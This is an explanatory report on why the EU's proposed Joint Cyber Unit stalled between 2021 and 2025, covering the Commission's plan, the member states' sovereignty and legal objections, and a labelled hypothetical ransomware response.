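# The EU Joint Cyber Unit: why it stalled, and what that means for joint bodies to handle AI emergencies

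## How the EU responds to large cyberattacks

The Joint Cyber Unit was a planned platform through which Europe's civilian, police, diplomatic and military cyber specialists would share information and help one another during a large cyberattack. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set out the plan in *Commission Recommendation of 23.6.2021 on building a Joint Cyber Unit* (2021) and asked the member states to complete the unit by 30 June 2023. Four months after the Commission's recommendation, the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 member states meet, agreed only to explore the idea, in *Council Conclusions on exploring the potential of the Joint Cyber Unit initiative* (2021). Nobody built the unit, and when the Council rewrote the EU's plan for cyber crises in *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), it did not list the unit among the bodies with a role.

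That list was already long in 2021, which is one reason why the member states hesitated to add to it.

### Four communities and their bodies

When hackers shut down a hospital or a power company, that country's authorities respond first. Every member state has at least one computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, whose technicians analyse attacks and help victims recover, and at least one authority that manages cyber crises. EU bodies matter mostly in a "large-scale incident", which the Council of the EU now defines as one that exceeds a member state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two member states. In 2021 the Commission used only the second test, so an attack that overwhelmed only one small country would not have counted.

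The specialists fall into four groups, which EU officials call cyber communities: civilian cybersecurity, law enforcement, diplomacy and defence. Their priorities differ in the same incident. A technician wants to wipe the infected machines and get the hospital running again, while a detective wants the disks preserved as evidence. A diplomat needs to know which government was behind the attack, and the armed forces need to know whether their own networks are next.

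The civilian community has the most bodies and networks at EU level. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports national authorities, runs exercises and provides the secretariat for the two networks that connect them. National response teams exchange technical information through the CSIRTs Network. EU-CyCLONe connects the officials who manage cyber crises in each member state and passes their assessments to political leaders. CERT-EU protects the EU's own institutions and coordinates the response when a major attack hits them.

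The European Cybercrime Centre at Europol, the EU's police agency, has supported national police investigations since 2013. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, prepares joint responses to hostile states, which can go as far as sanctions on individual hackers. Its intelligence centre, INTCEN, writes threat assessments for the whole EU, but it depends on intelligence that member states send voluntarily, as the Council of the EU pointed out in October 2021. Of the four communities, defence remains the most national. Governments command their own military cyber units, and the European Defence Agency helps them work together. A 2021 chart, *EU Cybersecurity Ecosystem*, shows about twenty bodies and programmes across the four communities, with the new Joint Cyber Unit coordinating them.

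### Three levels of response

The EU divides its response to a large cyberattack into technical, operational and political levels. The Commission introduced these levels in a 2017 plan called the Blueprint, and the Council kept them in the 2025 version. To see how the levels connect, suppose attackers hide malicious code in a software update, and hospitals in three member states lose their systems overnight.

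At the technical level, the CSIRT in each of the three countries helps its own hospitals. The teams use the CSIRTs Network to swap samples of the code, work out how it got in and look for a way to stop it. In *EU Cyber Crisis Management 2.0*, CERT-EU calls this arguably the busiest level, because the teams deal with every incident, small or big. If the case looks serious, the CSIRTs Network advises EU-CyCLONe on whether it may be a large-scale incident.

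EU-CyCLONe handles the operational level. Its members estimate how far the damage will spread, propose measures to limit it and brief the Council. Although this level is called operational, they do not direct anyone, and each government decides what to do on its own territory.

At the political level, ministers in the Council can ask for briefings and decide whether to answer a hostile state with diplomatic measures. The member state holding the Council's rotating presidency can also activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response, an arrangement for major crises of any kind. Its lighter mode increases reporting and information sharing between member states. In its full mode, the presidency calls round tables to steer the response.

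A government that needs extra help can turn to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of incident-response services that the EU set up under a December 2024 law. The Council aims for help to arrive within 24 hours of the request.

The links between these parts are weaker than an organisation chart would suggest. Each network decides for itself whether to go into crisis mode. In June 2025 the member states had no common scale for the severity of an incident, and the Council of the EU gave EU-CyCLONe 24 months to agree on one. Most of the system also sits within the civilian community. The Council asked the CSIRTs Network to consider inviting Europol to take part in its work, and asked both to set up points of contact. It also asked the two civilian networks to identify possible ways to cooperate with the armed forces. These requests were modest compared with the Commission's 2021 proposal to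 put all four communities on one platform.

### How much a state hands over

The three levels describe who talks to whom, but not how much each state gives up, which was the subject of most of the argument over the Joint Cyber Unit. Operational pooling means that states go beyond consulting one another and place staff, tools or information under a shared arrangement that can act. Arrangements between states vary in degree, and a five-step scale is enough to sort them.

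| Rung | What a state hands over | Example from cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sharing information | Facts about an attack | National teams exchange samples of malicious code in the CSIRTs Network |
| 2. Coordinating national actions | Some freedom over method and timing, case by case | Crisis managers in EU-CyCLONe propose measures that each government then carries out itself |
| 3. Lending teams on request | Experts or paid services, for one emergency | The EU Cybersecurity Reserve sends responders to a country that asks for them |
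| 4. Standing joint team | Staff who train together before any emergency | Cyber Rapid Response Teams, which some member states run in common |
| 5. Joint command | The decision itself | An EU duty officer orders a Spanish team into the network of a Polish grid operator (no EU body has this power) |

At the two lowest levels, every expert stays at home and takes orders from the same employer as before. Pooling in the full sense begins with lending, when one country sends people or money to help with another country's emergency. A visiting team sees the inside of the host's networks, including the weak points, so the host must trust it a good deal.

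The Cybersecurity Reserve is an unusual form of lending because its responders work for private companies that the EU has contracted in advance, so a government that calls on it does not take officials away from a neighbour. The Cyber Rapid Response Teams (CRRTs) are a project coordinated by Lithuania under Permanent Structured Cooperation, a treaty framework in which groups of member states run defence projects together. The CRRTs also deploy on request, but they rank one level higher because the teams exist before a request comes. Their members look for vulnerabilities between incidents and help to monitor elections. Only the states that joined the project supply staff, though the teams can assist other member states, EU institutions and partner countries.

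### Laws, recommendations and conclusions

An arrangement on any rung can have a firm or a flimsy legal basis. A regulation is EU law that applies directly in every member state. The Cybersecurity Reserve is based on a regulation, the Cyber Solidarity Act. A directive is also law, but it sets a result that each state must achieve through rules made by its own parliament and government. A 2016 directive set up the CSIRTs Network, and a 2022 directive gave EU-CyCLONe its legal tasks.

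EU recommendations are not legally binding. The Commission can issue one alone, as it did in 2017 and 2021, and so can the Council, as it did with the 2025 blueprint. Digital Policy Alert classes the blueprint as a "non-binding instrument" in *EU Member States adopted European Commission proposal on EU Blueprint* (2025). Council conclusions are political statements by ministers and have no legal force either. They are useful to the Commission mainly for judging how far governments will go.

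Commission recommendations can have practical effects. Member states set up EU-CyCLONe as a voluntary network in response to the Commission's 2017 recommendation, and by December 2020 the Commission was proposing to write it into law. The Joint Cyber Unit could have developed in a similar way, from a recommendation to working habits and then perhaps a legal basis. But EU-CyCLONe required little of its members, because it coordinates national actions and doesn't borrow staff. Recommendations work well for setting out tasks that states already accept, but much less well for getting them to take on new ones.

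### From a campaign promise to a plan, 2019 to March 2021

In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen briefly proposed a "joint Cyber Unit" in *Political Guidelines*, her programme as candidate for President of the Commission. She wrote that Europe had to move from "need to know", the rule that people see secret documents only if their task requires it, to "need to share". The unit would "speed up information sharing" and better protect Europe. She proposed only this basic form of cooperation and did not mention teams, equipment or mutual assistance.

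The plan had grown by the end of 2020. The Commission consulted member states and EU bodies between July and November, partly during an exercise for the heads of the national cybersecurity authorities. In December the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief, the High Representative, published *The EU's Cybersecurity Strategy for the Digital Decade*, which has a section on the unit and names two gaps. First, the four communities had no common space to work together in. Second, the existing networks were not making full use of the help their members could give one another, and there was no platform for working with private companies during an attack.

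The unit was to prepare the communities for a crisis, maintain a shared picture of current threats, and reinforce the joint response and the recovery. The Commission proposed to build it in four steps. Officials would first map existing capabilities, then agree on a framework for cooperation and assistance. The third step, which went well beyond information sharing, was to put the framework into operation with resources from the participants. Industry and other partners would join in the fourth.

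The Commission also tried to reassure national governments. It said the unit would not be a separate new body or affect the powers of national authorities, and would serve as a "backstop" that participants could draw on when several communities had to work closely together. Yet in the same section the Commission wrote that it wanted the unit to become "the heart of EU cybersecurity operational cooperation". A national official could reasonably ask how a platform with no powers of its own would take on that role, and whether it would gain powers once it did. The Commission promised to set out the process, milestones and timeline by February 2021.

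They had not appeared by the end of February. In March the member states responded to the strategy as a whole, and from outside their response looked favourable to the unit. Sophie Petitjean wrote in *EU-27 eager for Commission to unveil recommendation for Joint Cyber Unit*, a report for the Brussels news service Agence Europe, that the Council had welcomed the coming proposal. The Council's press announcement of 22 March, reprinted by the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence, listed the definition of a joint cyber unit among the areas for action in the coming years.

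The text that the governments had negotiated was less enthusiastic. National cyber officials went through the draft at meetings in February and early March and settled it on 9 March. In that version, the Council of the EU's *Draft Council conclusions on the EU's Cybersecurity Strategy for the Digital Decade* (2021), ministers "welcome" the strategy and "look forward" to several of its parts, but merely "await" the proposal on the Joint Cyber Unit. The Portuguese version of the text that the Council of the EU (2021) adopted on 22 March makes the same distinction, with plain *aguarda* ("awaits") for the unit and the warmer *aguarda com expectativa* for other plans. Diplomats choose such verbs with care, but one verb should not be given too much weight, since the Council also used it for the Commission's plan to link up national centres that monitor networks for attacks.

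The conditions in the same sentence matter more. Governments wanted the unit to add value and simplify the EU's crisis arrangements. They wanted the work to proceed openly and step by step, "avoiding duplication and overlap", and to respect the member states' powers. They made much the same demands again in October. The member states were therefore open to the unit in March 2021, but on conditions that the Commission could read before it wrote its proposal.

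They also knew by then that the proposal would be a recommendation, because Margaritis Schinas, a Vice-President of the Commission, had said so in a speech on 18 March. The unit would therefore depend on the consent of each participating government. The Commission published the proposal on 23 June.

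## The Commission's case for a joint unit

In May 2021, a month before the Commission published its proposal, two criminal groups carried out attacks with ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. Conti attacked the computer systems of Ireland's health service and caused major disruption in many hospitals. Darkside forced the Colonial Pipeline, the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, offline for nearly a week, and drivers began panic buying. According to the BBC's *EU wants emergency team for 'nightmare' cyber-attacks*, Margaritis Schinas called the pipeline attack the "nightmare scenario" that Europe had to prepare against. He presented the unit on 23 June with Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market.

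### Shared threats, separate defenders

The Commission's written case started from the way attacks spread across borders. Its *Report on implementation of the EU's Cybersecurity Strategy for the Digital Decade* (2021), published on the same day as the Recommendation, cited the attack on SolarWinds, an American software company. Hackers got into the company's product in 2020, used it to reach customers and went unnoticed for months. Some 18,000 organisations were potentially at risk, and the victims included six EU institutions, bodies and agencies. In early 2021 attackers used newly found flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a common email server, against hundreds of thousands of machines around the world. Such a campaign can look small from any one capital. A team in Vienna might find a few odd logins at a ministry while a team in Lisbon finds the same logins at a bank, and neither would know that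 the two were connected.

The Commission also argued that Europe's cyber defenders did not work together closely enough. It credited the CSIRTs Network with major progress but found that the gaps identified in its December 2020 strategy remained. It warned that without a common platform, the cyber communities risked dealing with attacks "in silos". In its press release, *Commission proposes a Joint Cyber Unit to step up response* (2021), it complained that these communities "too often operate separately".

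The Commission also took up von der Leyen's call to move from "need to know" to "need to share". An official with a warning would first ask who could be hurt by not having it, and would need a reason to withhold it. The Commission asked for secure channels that could carry classified material between communities, and suggested building on SIENA, the network European police forces use to exchange messages with Europol.

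The Commission's case covered practical help as well as information. It argued that trained experts and good equipment can prevent serious damage, and that a state in a crisis should be able to count on help from all four communities, with defence joining "where appropriate". It added that Europeans were only as well protected as their weakest link, which would give even a well-defended state a reason to help its neighbours.

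The argument about silos is plausible, but the Commission offered little evidence for it. The Recommendation contains no example of an attack that did more damage because a shared platform was missing. The Dutch government noted in its review of the proposal that the Commission had not prepared an impact assessment, the study of costs and alternatives that usually comes with a major EU law. Governments therefore had no estimate of how much time or money a joint response would save. Officials told reporters that incidents in Europe had risen from 432 in 2019 to 756 in 2020. That 75% increase does not show how many incidents crossed a border or were too much for the national team to handle.

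### A platform without a body of its own

The Commission kept its promise not to make the unit a separate body and proposed a "virtual and physical platform". The virtual part would be secure online tools for exchanging warnings, files and requests for help. The physical part would be office space in Brussels, next to CERT-EU and a new local office of ENISA, where experts from the different communities could work side by side in an emergency. ENISA would set up both parts and act as secretariat, and the proposal did not provide for a director.

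Some press accounts gave a different impression. The Record's *EU announces Joint Cyber Unit to respond to large scale security incidents* (2021), for example, has the phrase "new agency". An EU agency needs a regulation, and the Parliament and the Council would have had to negotiate its powers, staff and budget. A platform needed only the agreement of the participants, who would sign memoranda of understanding setting out which experts and equipment they would make available and how others could call on them. The Commission could move quickly this way, but such memoranda normally create no obligations that a court can enforce. The unit would therefore have had no way to hold a participant to its commitments if it changed its mind.

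The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on building a Joint Cyber Unit* (2021) sets out step by step what the participants were to build on this platform. They would begin with an inventory of Europe's existing resources, covering the names and skills of recognised professionals, tools for handling incidents, training courses and intelligence reports. This may have been the most practical idea in the plan, because a crisis manager who urgently needed someone with experience of hospital systems could use it to find one. However, the inventory would also show other governments where a country was short of skills.

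The inventory would feed into an EU Cybersecurity Incident and Crisis Response Plan, which would set out who does what, which channels to use and when a request for help qualifies. To decide which requests qualified, the participants needed a common scale for the severity of incidents. They also needed national crisis plans to build on, but the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the directive that would require countries to write them. The Commission wanted the EU plan drafted by mid-2022, but the common scale was still missing three years after that.

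Participants would also write a joint situation report. ENISA already produced a regular technical report on incidents and threats, and the new one would add what the police, the diplomats and INTCEN knew. Some of the information would come from Security Operations Centres, teams that watch networks for signs of intrusion. The Commission planned to link these centres in a "European Cyber Shield". It also hoped that participants could contribute to attribution, or identifying who was behind an attack, both in criminal cases and in politics. Its cautious wording ("may allow participants to contribute") was justified, because publicly blaming another state for an attack is a serious diplomatic act.

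The Commission offered to fund the platform through the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's budget line for digital technology, which would cover secure channels, training and detection tools. It also mentioned the European Defence Fund as a possible extra source for military cyber capabilities. Most of the people would come from national authorities, and even the support from EU bodies depended on available budget and staff.

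The Commission planned to bring in private firms last, in the final six months of its schedule. Security companies would share what they knew about threats and supply incident responders, so that the unit could grow quickly in a large attack. Operators of essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, would get a channel for seeking advice. In SecurityWeek's *EU Announces New Joint Cyber Unit to Protect Against Critical Attacks*, Peter Starr of the security company Cyren pointed out that private specialists are usually the ones who discover breaches, and said it was unclear how the unit would work with them. The criticism is fair, because the Commission had itself listed the missing channel to private companies among the gaps, yet it left the remedy until last without giving a reason. Perhaps it thought governments would have to get used to sharing information with one another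 before they shared it with vendors.

### Who would take part

The Commission divided the members into operational participants, which would supply and mobilise resources, and supporting participants. Five of the seven operational participants were EU bodies: ENISA, Europol, CERT-EU, the Commission and the EEAS, including INTCEN. The other two, the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe, were networks of national authorities.

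Four supporting participants would join them:

- the European Defence Agency
- the chair of the NIS Cooperation Group, in which national authorities, the Commission and ENISA discuss cybersecurity policy
- the chair of the Horizontal Working Party on Cyber Issues, where national officials prepare the Council's work on cyber matters
- one representative of the relevant projects under Permanent Structured Cooperation, among them the CRRTs

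No member state had its own seat. National governments would act through the two networks, and national police mainly through Europol. Yet the Commission acknowledged that the member states held the operational capabilities, and it expected the unit to rely mainly on them. In the annex, it asked the operational participants to provide capabilities and all participants to manage them together "in line with agreed roles and responsibilities", but nobody had agreed on those roles yet. A national cybersecurity chief could see this as a request to contribute staff to a pool run by a group of mostly EU-level participants, although the Commission had promised to leave national powers untouched.

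The unit would have joined three communities fairly closely and the fourth, defence, loosely. Because military cyber units stay under national command, the European Commission wanted only "specific interfaces" between them and the unit, mainly through the diplomatic service.

### Remote assistance or teams on the ground

The EU Cybersecurity Rapid Reaction teams got the most attention of any part of the plan. Politico obtained a draft before the launch, and Hellard's *EU plans to launch bloc-wide cyber task force* reported from it that the teams would deploy to fight off hackers "in real-time". Information Security Buzz's *EU to Launch Rapid Response Cybersecurity Team* described them as able to "swoop in", which made them easy for readers to picture.

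In the Recommendation, the Commission legally defined a team as a group of recognised experts, notably from the member states' CSIRTs and with support from ENISA, CERT-EU and Europol, that is ready to "remotely assist" participants in large-scale incidents and crises. But the introductory part mentions experts and equipment "ready to be deployed to Member States", and in the annex the Commission wrote of deploying the teams through the platform in Brussels. Breton told reporters that the teams would give support both virtually and physically, and Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes new 'Joint Cyber Unit' for more cooperation* describes them as reacting "physically or otherwise".

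A remote team can study malicious code, read the logs the victim sends and advise on which backups are safe, and it can do this for two countries in one day. It cannot reinstall the software on several thousand infected computers by hand. A team on site can help with that, but it needs more of the host's trust and is away if the attack spreads to its own country.

Breton used the Conti attack on Ireland's health service to show what the teams could have done. He told reporters that the EU lacked the capacity to send a dedicated team quickly, and that every delay made things worse. That is a reasonable claim about the first days of an attack. But Paul Reid, the head of the health service, told a parliamentary committee the same week that repairs would take months and cost as much as €100 million, and a remote team could have taken over only a small part of that work. Ireland was also an awkward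 example because the attack hit only one member state, and so fell outside the Commission's definition of a large-scale incident. Officials could still have treated it as a "crisis", a word the Commission used throughout the Recommendation but never defined.

"Response" in the Commission's plan meant containing the damage and getting systems running again, not hitting back. ENISA told SecurityWeek that the capabilities "would still be on the national level" and that the unit would supply the tools and processes for using them quickly. The Rapid Reaction teams fall between lending on request and a standing joint team in how much a state hands over. The experts would stay in their national jobs, but the Commission wanted them to train and hold exercises together before any emergency.

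### Four steps and a veto

The Commission gave itself and the member states two years to build all this.

| Step | Deadline | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define | 31 December 2021 | List the available experts and tools; begin working out the participants' roles |
| 2. Prepare | 30 June 2022 | Draft the EU response plan; hold joint exercises; finish the assessment of roles; send a report to the Council |
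| 3. Deploy | 31 December 2022 | Sign the memoranda; open the physical platform; coordinate the Rapid Reaction teams |
| 4. Expand and report | 30 June 2023 | Sign agreements with private companies; report on progress, with statistics |

The member states, the Commission and the High Representative were to review how well the unit worked and decide on its future by 30 June 2025.

A working group was responsible for the preparation. It had three co-chairs, one from the Commission, one from the High Representative and one chosen by the member states. The group was supposed to work by consensus, and the Commission allowed for changes to the timetable. By the end of step two, the group had to set out how the unit would be organised and who would do what. The Commission and the High Representative would turn its findings into a joint report and invite the Council to endorse it through conclusions.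 In the annex, step three begins "Following the Council's endorsement".

That clause gave the member states a veto. Any government could already stay out, since a recommendation binds nobody, but staying out would not stop the others. The Council as a whole could withhold its endorsement, and because it normally adopts conclusions by consensus, one determined government could delay the endorsement for everyone. Without it there would be no teams and no operational platform, however many states were willing to start.

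The Commission had sensible reasons for including the clause. The unit would depend on national experts, and it was more likely to get them if ministers had approved it. But the clause made the schedule tight. The European Commission's factsheet *Joint Cyber Unit* (2021) lists the report to the Council under step two, with a deadline of 30 June 2022. The unit was to enter its operational phase on the same day, and the participants were to have experts ready for the teams by then. That left no time for 27 governments to argue over the report. They gave their answer without waiting for it, in October 2021, before the end of step one.

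### An invented example: hospitals in two states

Suppose, as a made-up case, that the unit is running as planned in early 2023. On a Monday morning, ransomware disables the largest hospital in Slovenia and four hospitals in Portugal. By noon, the two national CSIRTs have compared samples through the CSIRTs Network and found the same malicious code. The attack has badly affected two member states, so it meets the Commission's definition of a large-scale incident.

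Under the Commission's plan, the unit provides mutual assistance only when one or more member states request it. If Slovenia asks for experts but Portugal thinks it can cope and asks only for information, no team goes to work on the Portuguese hospitals.

ENISA, as secretariat, searches the inventory for people who know hospital systems and finds them in the Dutch, Estonian and Spanish CSIRTs, which release them under the memoranda. The experts start remotely, analysing the code and the logs that their Slovenian colleagues upload, with support from staff at ENISA, CERT-EU and Europol. Europol recognises the gang from a case in another country and asks the hospital to copy the infected disks before anyone wipes them. INTCEN looks for signs that a foreign state is involved. By evening the two governments have agreed on what to tell the public, and ministers in the Council have a single report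 from the unit.

So far, national authorities have made the decisions, not an EU commander. The Slovenian authorities decided what the experts could see and do in the hospital's network. The Dutch, Estonian and Spanish authorities agreed to send their people, and could have refused because the recommendation was non-binding. The hard case is if Portugal changes its mind on Wednesday and only one team is free. The Commission had not settled who would choose between the two countries, leaving that to the response plan and the memoranda, which the participants still had to write.

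In June 2021 Slovenia could have had much of this help, but only piece by piece. Its technicians could exchange samples in the CSIRTs Network. Its police could call on Europol, which had a central role in the round-the-clock emergency protocol for major cyberattacks that the Council adopted in 2018. For extra staff, Slovenia would have had to ask friendly governments or turn to the CRRTs, teams of 8 to 12 experts from six other member states, according to the European Defence Agency's *Activation of first capability developed under PESCO points to strength of cooperation* (2022). There was no EU-wide list of available people, no agreed form for requesting help, and no shared place for police and technicians to work. The unit would have saved time, mostly in the first day or two, but would not have added to the number of experts in Europe.

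### Supporters and their reasons

Breton defended the plan as a way to put existing practice in order. National teams already cooperated during attacks, he said at the launch, "but in a disorganised way". Agence Europe reported that he urged lawmakers not to lower their sights and warned that governments in the Council might divide over national sovereignty. Schinas may have made that division more likely. In *Remarks by Vice-President Schinas at the press conference*, he announced that the Commission had taken cybersecurity "out of the tech silo" and that it was now an issue of national security. He meant to convey urgency, but the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

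ENISA welcomed the unit. Its director, Juhan Lepassaar, said in ENISA's *EU Boost against cyberattacks* that the unit would build stronger relationships between Europe's cyber bodies and give them an effective framework for managing crises. ENISA knew the existing networks from the inside, so its opinion deserves some weight, but it also stood to gain, because the unit would have given it another secretariat to run and more work for the Brussels office that the Commission approved on the day it proposed the unit.

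Supporters outside the institutions had less at stake. Patrick Calvar, a security adviser at the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, argued in *Why the Time is Ripe for an EU Joint Cyber Unit* (2021) that EU countries faced the same attacks and that a state could not easily find the money and people to defend against them alone. He considered the unit "fully warranted" and compared it with Europe's joint work against terrorism. But he insisted that intelligence had to remain national as long as the EU was not a federal state, because its members' interests could differ. The Commission had not asked states to merge their services, but it did want classified information to move between the communities, and Calvar's support for that was much more conditional.

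The Parliament gave the plan its clearest political backing. The European Parliament's *Stanje zmogljivosti kibernetske obrambe EU* (2021) records a debate in Strasbourg on 5 October in which Urmas Paet, the Estonian liberal who had drafted the Parliament's report on cyber defence, said a joint cyber unit "is needed". He also called trust "one of the big obstacles" and recommended common exercises to build it. Jérôme Rivière, speaking for the far-right Identity and Democracy group, opposed the report as another transfer of power from nations to Brussels. Maximilian Krah, a German member of the same group, was ready to vote for it with reservations, including about new European authorities doing what national ones could do better.

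Two days later MEPs adopted the report by 591 votes to 65, with 26 abstentions. The report covered cyber defence as a whole, from sanctions to cooperation with NATO, and the unit was only one of its many recommendations. MEPs also wanted the unit for a narrower purpose than the Commission did. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs demand common EU cyber defensive capabilities*, it would remedy the lack of information sharing among EU institutions, bodies and agencies. The Parliament had no vote on sending Dutch or Estonian experts to help a Slovenian hospital, which was up to the Dutch and Estonian governments.

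## The member states' case for keeping control of the response

National governments employed most of the technicians and detectives the Joint Cyber Unit would have needed. The Commission wanted governments to make them available through a platform on which EU bodies held five of the seven operational seats. On 19 October 2021, ministers replied with 26 paragraphs of Council conclusions that were polite about the idea but promised almost nothing. They had a serious argument for their caution, and parts of it are hard to answer.

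### A hundred days of drafting

On 28 June 2021 the Commission presented its plan to national officials in the Horizontal Working Party on Cyber Issues. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency from July, ran the talks. Officials gave their views on 7 and 14 July, received a first draft on 23 July, went through it on 8 and 29 September and reached agreement on 6 October, 100 days after the Commission's presentation. The Council of the EU's *Explorer le potentiel de l'initiative consistant à créer une unité conjointe* (2021), the French version of the final draft, lists the dates.

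The Council's reply was mainly the work of officials who follow cyber policy for their governments, with little involvement from ministers. Agence Europe's *Creation of a joint cyber unit* reported that Slovenia put the draft forward for formal adoption "without further discussion". The General Affairs Council, made up of the ministers who handle EU business that cuts across departments, adopted it on 19 October, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts conclusions on potential for a Joint Cyber Unit*. The reply was cautious from the start. Slovenia's July draft, which came a month after the Commission published its plan, already had the words "exploring the potential" in its title.

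The drafts changed a little. The Slovenian presidency presented a revised version on 22 September. Mangin, who had a copy, reported in *Joint Cyber Unit, Member States want to keep room for manoeuvre* that the presidency wanted to leave governments a wide margin in a crisis. He saw this partly as an answer to MEPs who had asked in July whether the member states were willing to make concessions. In the September version, Slovenia warned that unless all member states took part in decisions "at every step", the unit "cannot function effectively". By October, officials had replaced the warning with a milder request for working methods that would let every state take part, but they kept the sentence giving member states "primary responsibility" for responding to incidents that affect them.

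### What the ministers agreed to

The Council of the EU spent 17 paragraphs on principles and existing cooperation before mentioning the Commission's plan. In paragraph 18 it "acknowledges" the Recommendation as "an initiative to be considered". The French version has *prend acte*, which is closer to "takes note". Elsewhere in the conclusions, the Council "welcomes" the progress of the existing networks and the Commission's plan for common security rules in the EU's own institutions. The ministers' adjectives are more revealing than the verb "acknowledge", which they also use for the progress of the CRRTs, the joint teams that some of their own governments run. They wrote six times of a "potential" Joint Cyber Unit, and referred to a "possible" working group and the unit's "possible future participants".

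| Question | European Commission, June 2021 | Council of the EU, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a unit? | Yes, complete by 30 June 2023 | Perhaps; no date |
| What comes first? | List experts and tools, and begin to work out roles | Strengthen the networks within each community, then look for gaps in information sharing |
| Must states contribute? | They "should" have experts ready by mid-2022 | Any contribution is voluntary |
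| Rapid Reaction teams and EU crisis plan | Central to the unit | Need "further reflection" |
| Who steers the working group? | Three co-chairs, one of them chosen by the member states | The Council, with all member states represented |
| Legal footing | Memoranda between participants | A legal basis needs "further consideration" |

The Council's biggest change was to the unit's purpose. The Commission wanted a platform that could lend experts and train them together beforehand, which would require states to hand over a good deal. The Council went back to what required the least of them. It asked first for a thorough map of who lacked what information, and only then for an agreement on what the unit's aims might be. It left anything operational to "possible further steps", once governments had built up trust. Ministers also remarked that different aims might need different solutions and different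 people, which implied doubt about whether one platform for all four cyber communities made sense.

The Commission had already set milestones, but the Council treated the schedule as undecided and invited "the EU and its Member States" to set milestones and a timeline. It gave nobody a deadline, and by addressing 27 governments and all the EU institutions at once, it left unclear who should start.

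### Why a government would want the last word

A government answers for the hospitals, ministries and power stations on its territory. If the response to an attack fails, a minister has to explain the failure to a national parliament and may lose office over it, while an official at ENISA or the Commission faces neither. The people who will take the blame can reasonably insist on taking the decisions, and this was the main reason for the sentence about primary responsibility.

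Responding to an attack also involves political and intelligence choices. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has broken into the Slovenian foreign ministry. Technicians could remove the intruders immediately, or leave them in place for a week to see which documents they open and learn what the foreign government wants to know. The right choice depends on Slovenia's relations with that government and perhaps on other operations that only a few people in Ljubljana know about. A visiting team with orders to get systems running again would probably end the intrusion at once, for good professional reasons, and could do harm without ever finding out.

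Saying publicly who was behind an attack raises the same difficulty. The Commission hoped the unit could help with attribution. The Council restated that attribution is a sovereign decision for each member state, made case by case. One government may want to accuse a hostile state at once, while another, with citizens in that state's prisons, prefers to wait. A shared report that clearly identified one culprit would make it harder for the second government to wait.

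The member states also had a good argument that the Commission had designed a platform, a plan and a set of teams before showing exactly where cooperation failed. The Dutch government made this point in *Fiche* (Kaag, 2021), the assessment its foreign minister sent to parliament on 27 August. Member states already worked together on a large number of incidents through the existing networks, so the government saw added value mainly in cases where cooperation among the networks, or among states and EU bodies, fell short. If that is right, a government should want to know how many such cases there are, and what went wrong in them, before it agrees to a remedy. The Commission had not supplied a map of the gaps that would answer this.

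Governments were also still setting up the crisis arrangements they already had. EU-CyCLONe had existed only since 2020, and the Council and Parliament had not finished the directive that would give it a legal basis and require national crisis plans. Officials could reasonably ask to finish this work before starting on the Joint Cyber Unit, even apart from the risk of duplication and the shortage of experts.

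The last argument is that the unit needed the member states' consent to work. It would have had almost no staff of its own, so it would have depended on national chiefs releasing good people in an emergency, when they might also be needed at home. A chief who felt overruled in one emergency could send junior staff to the next. The Council called an "incremental, transparent and inclusive process" essential for trust, and for the states lending staff this was a practical concern.

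These arguments support a national veto over what foreign experts do in national networks, but they don't support doing without the experts. When criminals attacked Ireland's health service in May 2021, the Irish government had full control of the response and still faced months of repairs. Primary responsibility is less useful to a state with too few people to exercise it. The Council partly acknowledged this when it asked for simpler procedures for those who seek "assistance and solidarity", though it did not say who would supply the help.

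### The legal argument

The EU has only the powers that the member states gave it in two treaties, and the governments' legal case draws on both. The Commission issued its plan under Article 292 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows it to make recommendations. In Kaag's letter, the Dutch government explained that it thought the Commission could use that power here because the plan dealt with the single market and the area of freedom, security and justice, where the EU shares its powers with the member states. On that basis the Recommendation was lawful. It was also not binding, so in strict legal terms it could not take any powers away from a government.

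The main objection rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), under which "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Council of the EU restated this rule in October and added that it also applies "in the domain of cybersecurity".

Nobody disputes the rule, but its reach is uncertain. Ransomware in a supermarket chain is a crime and a commercial problem, while the same software in a defence ministry is a matter of national security. A power grid falls somewhere between the two, and one large-scale incident could hit all three at once. Governments cannot settle the matter just by invoking national security, because the EU's Court of Justice held in October 2020, in cases about phone and internet data, that acting to protect it does not in itself exempt a state from EU law.

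The Commission's text was not binding, but its recommendation on national crisis plans shows how it could touch on binding law. The Commission recommended that member states adopt such plans and build the EU plan on them. It cited the draft directive, in which it had proposed to make national plans compulsory and prescribe their contents. The Dutch government saw compulsory plans as in tension with Article 4(2) TEU, arguing that a state must be free to decide which national security matters go into its own plan. This was the most precise legal objection any government made, but it was narrow. The compulsion came from the directive, where ministers had a vote and could remove it without changing the Joint Cyber Unit.

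EU-CyCLONe gave member states another reason to be wary, since the Commission had proposed in December 2020 to write that voluntary network into law. Their officials could suspect that the Commission would likewise turn the 2022 memoranda into a regulation by 2025.

#### ENISA's powers

The next objection concerned ENISA, the agency that would run the platform. The Commission cited Article 7 of the 2019 Cybersecurity Act, which sets out ENISA's operational tasks, beside nearly every job it gave the unit. Under that article, ENISA supports cooperation between the member states and can help a state that asks, for example with expertise during a serious incident. During the negotiations on the Act, governments had stressed that the agency was to support operational work at their request, not carry it out itself.

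In June 2021 the Commission went a little further, writing that ENISA should "ensure the coordination and support of Member States" inside the unit. It based the establishment and "coordinated deployment" of the Rapid Reaction teams partly on Article 7(4), which allows ENISA to assist national teams but not to set up or send out multinational ones. The Commission could answer that the teams would belong to the participants and that ENISA would only organise the meetings. The difference between supporting and coordinating is small on paper, but in an emergency the coordinator proposes which of two countries gets the available team.

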